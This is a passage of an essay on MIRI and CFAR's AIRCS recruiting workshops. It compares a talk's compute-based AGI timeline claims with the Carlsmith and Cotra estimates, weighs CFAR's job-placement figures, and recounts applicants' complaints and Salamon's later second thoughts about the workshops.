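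Shlegeris gave another 70-minute talk, about when AGI might arrive. Milchior's one-paragraph summary is the only account of it, and Shlegeris did not discuss it in his reply, so the details may be wrong. According to the summary, he multiplied how often a neuron fires by the number of neurons in a brain and the number of living creatures on Earth. He then multiplied the number of processors by their speed and memory, and compared the two results. By this comparison, today's supercomputers and tomorrow's ordinary computers should be able to simulate a human, and tomorrow's supercomputers should be able to simulate the whole evolution of life. Since nobody had done anything close to this, he asked the participants what was wrong with the timeline.

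Two reports from later in 2020 make it possible to check the arithmetic. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts, including Dalrymple, for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating point operations (single additions or multiplications) per second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain. He found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ would be needed. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, performs about 4 × 10¹⁷ per second.

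Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation in all of evolution as part of a forecast of when AI would transform the world. According to Epoch AI's summary of her draft, she assumed that the average ancestor had the computing power of a nematode, the group of worms that includes *C. elegans*, and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. She estimated the total since the first neurons at about 10⁴¹ operations. Over a billion years, that comes to some 3,000 operations per second for each animal.

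| Computation | Operations | Time on Fugaku at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| One second of a human brain, at Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ | 1/400 of a second |
| A brain from birth to age 32, at the same rate | 10²⁴ | about a month |
| The same 32 years, with Epoch AI's higher figure | 10²⁷ | about 80 years |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | about 8 × 10¹⁵ years |

The claim about a single brain holds up fairly well, at least for raw speed, but the claim about evolution does not. Fugaku would need more than 500,000 times the age of the universe to finish the computation. A machine that could finish in a year would have to be about 8 × 10¹⁵ times as fast as Fugaku, which is 53 doublings. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, so the same money would buy such a machine after about 130 years. But she also expected the price to stop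 falling after a millionfold drop. Milchior answered in the session that one would also have to simulate the creatures' environments and interactions, which would widen the gap further because Cotra's total covers only their nervous systems.

He kept his more basic objection to himself. Programs do not work by default, he thought, and a computer big enough to simulate evolution will not do so unless someone has worked out how. The talk reminded him of students who asked why their program did not work, when he wondered why they had expected it to. Carlsmith makes much the same point. His estimate is conditional on having the right software, "which may be very hard to create", and he adds that memory and the speed of moving data are separate limits. Training Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, more than a brain performs in 32 years at Carlsmith's rate, yet it did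 not produce the equivalent of an adult human. Shlegeris did not think that hardware was the obstacle either. He told the Stanford students that renting as much computing power as a brain has might cost about $6 an hour, so expense could not explain why nobody had built AGI.

But Milchior's objection is weaker against machine learning than against ordinary programming, because developers do not write a trained model's abilities line by line. Training, as Carlsmith puts it, turns computation and data into software "you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". It takes a lot of computation. One image classifier needed about a billion times as much for training as it needs to classify a single picture. More hardware can supply more computation, which is why Cotra could treat computation as the main bottleneck. She gave only 10 per cent weight to the evolution estimate and 65 per cent to estimates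 of what it would take to train a neural network as powerful as a brain, mostly between 10³² and 10³⁷ operations. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, she was right that larger models would bring a boom in AI, but her forecast of AGI around the 2050s now looks too late. Most current estimates run from the late 2020s to the 2040s.

### Who would pay for the research

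Milchior's last discussion about the risk came just after the class on double crux. He was not sure the class had helped, but he came out of the discussion knowing where he and the staff differed, which is the purpose of a double crux. He was far more pessimistic than they were about the future of research. AGI and brain emulation might both need fundamental discoveries, and he did not believe companies would pay for a decade of work that brought in no money for years. He was sure they would not build anything on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider, especially since competitors could use whatever they discovered. As far as he knew, universities had less and less funding and needed their professors to publish quickly.

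He underestimated how much private money would go into AI. Companies have since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on AI data centres, many times what the collider cost to build. His narrower claim, that companies will not wait many years for income, has hardly been tested, because the AI companies found products to sell along the way. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and was selling a paid version by February 2023.

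## What the programme's figures and other accounts add

Milchior did not find a job in AI safety through AIRCS, and neither did most of the people who attended. CFAR published two counts of those who did. In an August newsletter, CFAR (2019) reported that eight alumni had found new full-time jobs in AI safety since the workshops began in February 2018. Roughly half of them said AIRCS had played a substantial role. CFAR did not include in the eight several others who had taken internships.

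The second count, from CFAR's December progress report, is of 12 graduates who had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research (CFAR, 2019). As far as CFAR could tell, AIRCS had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of these cases. MIRI had hired six graduates, and others had gone to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the research nonprofit Ought and OpenAI's alignment team. Three of the 12 had since left, two from internships and one from a full-time job, and were not working as alignment researchers.

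The share of cases in which AIRCS mattered rose from about half to three quarters between the two counts, but the workshops had not necessarily become more effective. The August figure covered only full-time jobs and relied on the alumni's own opinions. The December figure included internships but only technical work, and CFAR judged whether AIRCS had played a role. A "non-trivial" role is also an easier standard to meet than a "substantial" one.

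CFAR promised to explain its estimates in a document called "2019 Impact Data". On 30 December its executive director, Telleen-Lawton (2019), wrote in *CFAR's 2019 Fundraiser* that readers should expect posts about metrics from his colleague Dan Keys. CFAR does not seem to have published the document, so outsiders cannot tell what CFAR counted as non-trivial or whether it asked all 12 people.

### A rough success rate

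MIRI and CFAR ran about 16 AIRCS workshops in 2018 and 2019. With 15 to 20 participants at each, they filled between 240 and 320 places.

| Outcome by December 2019 | Number | Share of 320 places | Share of 240 places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job or internship in technical safety research | 12 | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| The same, with a "non-trivial causal role" for AIRCS | 9 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| Hired by MIRI | 6 | 1.9% | 2.5% |

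The rate per person must be higher, because some people took more than one place. Salamon mentioned participants who came back several times over months or years, and CFAR's August newsletter describes a workshop that summer just for alumni. The organisers did not say how many people returned, but if, for illustration, returning participants took a quarter of the places, the 12 outcomes would have come from 180 to 240 people, a rate of 5 to 7 per cent.

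The count also stopped early, so someone who attended in the autumn of 2019 had only a few weeks to change career before CFAR reported. CFAR expected more alumni to move into alignment research later, since similar programmes had often had effects a couple of years afterwards.

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams that work on a research project with a mentor for a few weeks. Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp* used surveys and participant tracking to estimate that 5 to 10 per cent of participants plausibly become AI safety researchers. The camp's organisers commissioned the assessment, and becoming a researcher is a different measure from taking a job or internship. Still, AIRCS does not look unusually good or bad by comparison, especially since it lasted four days.

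The table's last row is of limited use to an applicant like Milchior. Six hires from some 300 places is a low rate, but many participants may not have wanted a job at MIRI. A more useful figure would be the number of candidates MIRI assessed at the workshops, which neither organisation published. Six hires was a lot for MIRI, whose research staff grew by eight in those two years, although some of the six may have been interns or may have left.

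### Who would have joined anyway?

Even a complete list of careers would not show how many of these people would have gone into AI safety without AIRCS. CFAR conceded that even in the clearest cases it was "hard to confidently estimate counterfactuals", and thought that neither its staff nor the participants could predict well what would have happened if the participants had never met CFAR. Someone who credits a workshop for their career may be right, but they may also have been looking for a way into the field already and might have found another one a few months later.

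The difficulty is greatest for the people MIRI hired, who probably make up half of the 12. MIRI used the workshop as a stage in its hiring, so it played a causal role for anyone who came as a candidate, as any job interview does. If MIRI had relied on phone calls and coding tests instead, it might have hired some of the same people. CFAR may have allowed for this in its figure of nine, but outsiders can't check without the impact data.

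CFAR counted 66 technical alignment researchers at MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Berkeley centre CHAI, and the alignment teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended a workshop of some sort, but CFAR said only that workshops had played a non-trivial role in at least 15 of the careers. For 2020 it planned to hire someone to help Keys with the data, and to set up an outside advisory board that would publish reports on its progress. A stronger test would have compared participants with similar people whom the organisers had turned away.

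CFAR told donors that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI's research, and that anyone who thought little of that research should think correspondingly less of CFAR. In a review of AI safety charities, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2019, the reviewer thought the workshops seemed "very valuable" as a way in for technically talented people, whose shortage was one of the field's main bottlenecks, and noted that they had led to hires at MIRI and elsewhere. But the reviewer was judging the idea and its results without first-hand experience of the workshops, so a prospective participant can learn little from the review about what the four days were like.

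### Why the counts do not answer Milchior

The placement figures have almost no bearing on Milchior's main complaint, that the staff wanted candour from someone they were assessing. A workshop can send a dozen people into research and still be miserable for its candidates. In CFAR's figures, Milchior is one of the many participants with no job to report, grouped with people who loved the workshop, people who were bored, and people who found the field did not suit them.

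The complaint also gives no reason to doubt that 12 people found work. It would be relevant to the figures only if candidates' caution led MIRI to hire the wrong people or miss the right ones. That is possible, since Milchior held back some questions, but nobody has shown that such caution changed a hiring decision.

Participant surveys would be more relevant, particularly if they separated candidates from everyone else. CFAR asked people at its ordinary workshops whether they were glad they had come. The average answer at the most recent workshop was 9.6 out of 10, the highest since January 2016, according to CFAR's August newsletter. CFAR does not seem to have published a similar figure for AIRCS, though MIRI told its donors that participants loved the experience. Even a high average would call for some caution, because Milchior had to fill in the feedback form before he knew whether he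 had the job.

### Other participants and applicants

One commenter on Milchior's post claimed to have gone through an AIRCS workshop and left with "a similar amount of confusion", and thought that MIRI had lost out by not hiring Milchior. An organiser pointed out that the commenter had attended a different event, called "CFAR for ML", in September 2016. CFAR ran this event as a one-off experiment, without MIRI, on a grant from the Future of Life Institute. It combined most of an ordinary CFAR workshop with a final day of discussion about alignment. It had 23 participants and a smaller share of material about AI risk than recent AIRCS workshops.

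The commenter accepted the correction but said that many of Milchior's descriptions still seemed familiar. The organiser conceded that someone with that reaction might well have reacted the same way at AIRCS. The comment is therefore weak evidence about AIRCS. At most it suggests that CFAR's way of teaching had confused at least one other technically minded person three years earlier.

Viktoriya's complaint is about the application process, since she never reached a workshop. She is also the applicant who asked in 2021 whether MIRI was actually hiring, so the two posts describe one case. When Shlegeris rejected her in March 2020, he sent a list of tasks she could do to still impress him. Each looked like about a week's work. She completed one and reminded him of the deadline for an American work visa, but he did not reply before it passed. Two months later he wrote that the pandemic had disrupted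 hiring and that he had put her on a list of people to contact when it resumed. After her 2021 post he gave her general advice about finding a job in AI safety, and Salamon offered to talk but did not answer two messages. MIRI never contacted her about the job again.

Viktoriya suspected that MIRI had stopped needing programmers by the end of February 2020 and later used the pandemic as an excuse. A former MIRI staff member gave a more mundane explanation in the comments, saying that MIRI had tracked applications in a project-management program but nobody checked whether applicants were being overlooked. Applicants whom the staff did not know how to evaluate often waited a long time, and some never got an answer. Viktoriya replied that MIRI could hardly have forgotten her when she had publicly reminded it in 2021, and that it had hired three other people in the meantime.

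She was right that MIRI would not go back to hiring programmers as before. Her date is less convincing, because only two months earlier MIRI had told donors that it meant to keep growing. Milchior was luckier in one respect, because he received a clear answer within half a week. Viktoriya linked to several mostly negative impressions of MIRI, including an account by an applicant, evidently Milchior, who had felt "extremely awkward". She warned that self-selection could skew such a collection, since people with a grievance may be more likely to write.

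The best support for Milchior's account comes from someone who had helped to run AIRCS. In a September 2025 comment on *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025), this person described the workshops as "explicitly recruitment programs for MIRI" and "part of an extended interview process". Staff and participants assessed each other, and to some extent the staff introduced participants to MIRI's culture. Circling took up about a quarter of the time. The commenter believed, without being certain, that most or all participants had done a technical interview before MIRI invited them. If so, either Milchior was wrong to think that most of the others were not under consideration, or MIRI interviewed many people whom it did not mean to hire soon.

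This account fits Milchior's much better than it fits the assurance Milchior received that the workshop was not a job interview. The commenter described the same conflict from a teacher's position, writing that it could "feel callous" to spend days in deep personal conversation with people, trying to help them, and then decide rather quickly in a staff meeting that they had not made the cut. The staff discussed this tension at the time.

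The commenter still thought they had handled it well and knew of no participant they had exploited or treated badly. The commenter recalled that most people had a good experience whether or not MIRI hired them, and that the rest mostly felt they had wasted their time. These are a staff member's memories from at least five years later, and participants who felt worse may not have told the staff. Because the commenter was defending CFAR, the admissions about recruitment are more believable than the favourable overall judgement.

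### Why the workshops ended

The pandemic interrupted AIRCS, and the workshops never resumed, mainly because MIRI had discontinued the research programmes it used them to hire for. In a LessWrong discussion in October 2021, someone guessed that CFAR was about 60 per cent a hiring ground for MIRI. Salamon replied that this had been true for the last few years but no longer was. MIRI had covered the direct costs of AIRCS and lent researchers to help run it because it was hiring for those programmes. Once they ended, it had no reason to keep paying for the workshops.

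A former CFAR employee said that most of CFAR's effort from 2015 to 2018 did not go into finding people for MIRI, although its staff did look out for promising participants. By the same account, AIRCS began as a more or less independent project that sometimes used CFAR's logistical help, and became one of the two or three most important things CFAR did. Salamon said that she and probably some of her colleagues would still like to run similar workshops if other groups paid or sent researchers, though these would be less tied to MIRI.

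The AIRCS workshops had uses besides recruitment, as Salamon told Milchior in 2020, but they did not continue once MIRI stopped hiring for the research. This confirms how much they had depended on recruitment. Because that hiring had stopped, many of the later outcomes missing from CFAR's count would have had to come from organisations other than MIRI.

### Salamon's second thoughts

CFAR also stopped running its ordinary workshops for several years. Its November 2025 workshop was the first since 2022, according to CFAR's *November 2025 Workshop Pilot Program* (2025). When Salamon announced the restart, she wrote that in 2020 she had come to doubt some of her methods for getting many people to share the same information and outlook. She thought she had done too much of this in her work for CFAR and her recruitment for MIRI.

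Salamon went further that winter in a fundraising post, *What's going on at CFAR?* (2025). She wrote that most of CFAR's donations between 2012 and 2020 came from people worried about AI, who gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI or because they thought it would help in some other way. She had been frightened about AI all the time too. She was mainly interested in participants who might do good safety work, likely donors, and people who would spread the group's culture, and was too tired to care much about other skills participants might have taught her. Her main complaint about the old workshops was that the staff had often tried to do something "to" people without being equally willing to learn from them.

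Salamon was describing CFAR's workshops in general, not Milchior's in particular. But if she looked at AIRCS participants in the same way, the staff were assessing everyone, including those who had not applied for a job. Keeping some teachers out of MIRI's hiring discussions would then have helped candidates but changed the atmosphere little.

In the post, she also recalled that when people publicly suggested CFAR should do something differently, she used to feel that she had to change course, refute them or prevent such criticism in future, for instance by withholding information. In her friendly 2020 reply to Milchior, she gave thanks for the description of what had been distressing, but she wrote it during the period when, by her own account, public doubts about CFAR made her "freak out". That is another reason to trust what CFAR told donors about the purpose of AIRCS over what she told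 Milchior.

Duncan Sabien, who had worked at CFAR for several years and written its handbook, made a harsher criticism in a comment on the September announcement. He had come to believe some staff had agendas, often unstated, and that participants' interests might come second, third or lower. He thought this had not been a problem for at least 95 per cent of participants, and he declined to give details. Salamon rejected the charge, saying she had always felt a duty of care and had generally told the participant concerned when she had an agenda such as recruiting for AI safety. Readers cannot settle the dispute without particular cases, and Sabien was not writing specifically about AIRCS. Milchior, at least, knew from the start that MIRI was considering him.

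The new workshops no longer aim to recruit people for AI safety. Participants pay between $2,000 and $5,000 depending on their income, whereas AIRCS was free. Salamon reported that the instructors felt more relaxed in November, and that one had liked the participants for the first time "instead of feeling at war". She did not yet know whether CFAR could support itself this way, but said she would close it rather than go back to the old approach. In June 2026, *Upcoming CFAR Workshop* (Kingsley and pregreene, 2026) announced another workshop for that autumn.

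Elsewhere in AI safety, training is still often used to select people as well as teach them. Organisations have little time to supervise junior staff, so they prefer people whom a trusted colleague has already worked with, and fellowships have become a common way to get such a recommendation. *New talent is coming to AI safety* proposes joint recruitment, lists of candidates who have already passed an assessment, and easier ways for both sides to test their fit. Viktoriya eventually entered the field through one of these programmes, SERI MATS, after finding an ordinary machine-learning job in Germany.

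A participant wrote *My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* partly because there was "surprisingly little information online" about what happens at these workshops. Milchior earlier gave much the same reason for writing about AIRCS.
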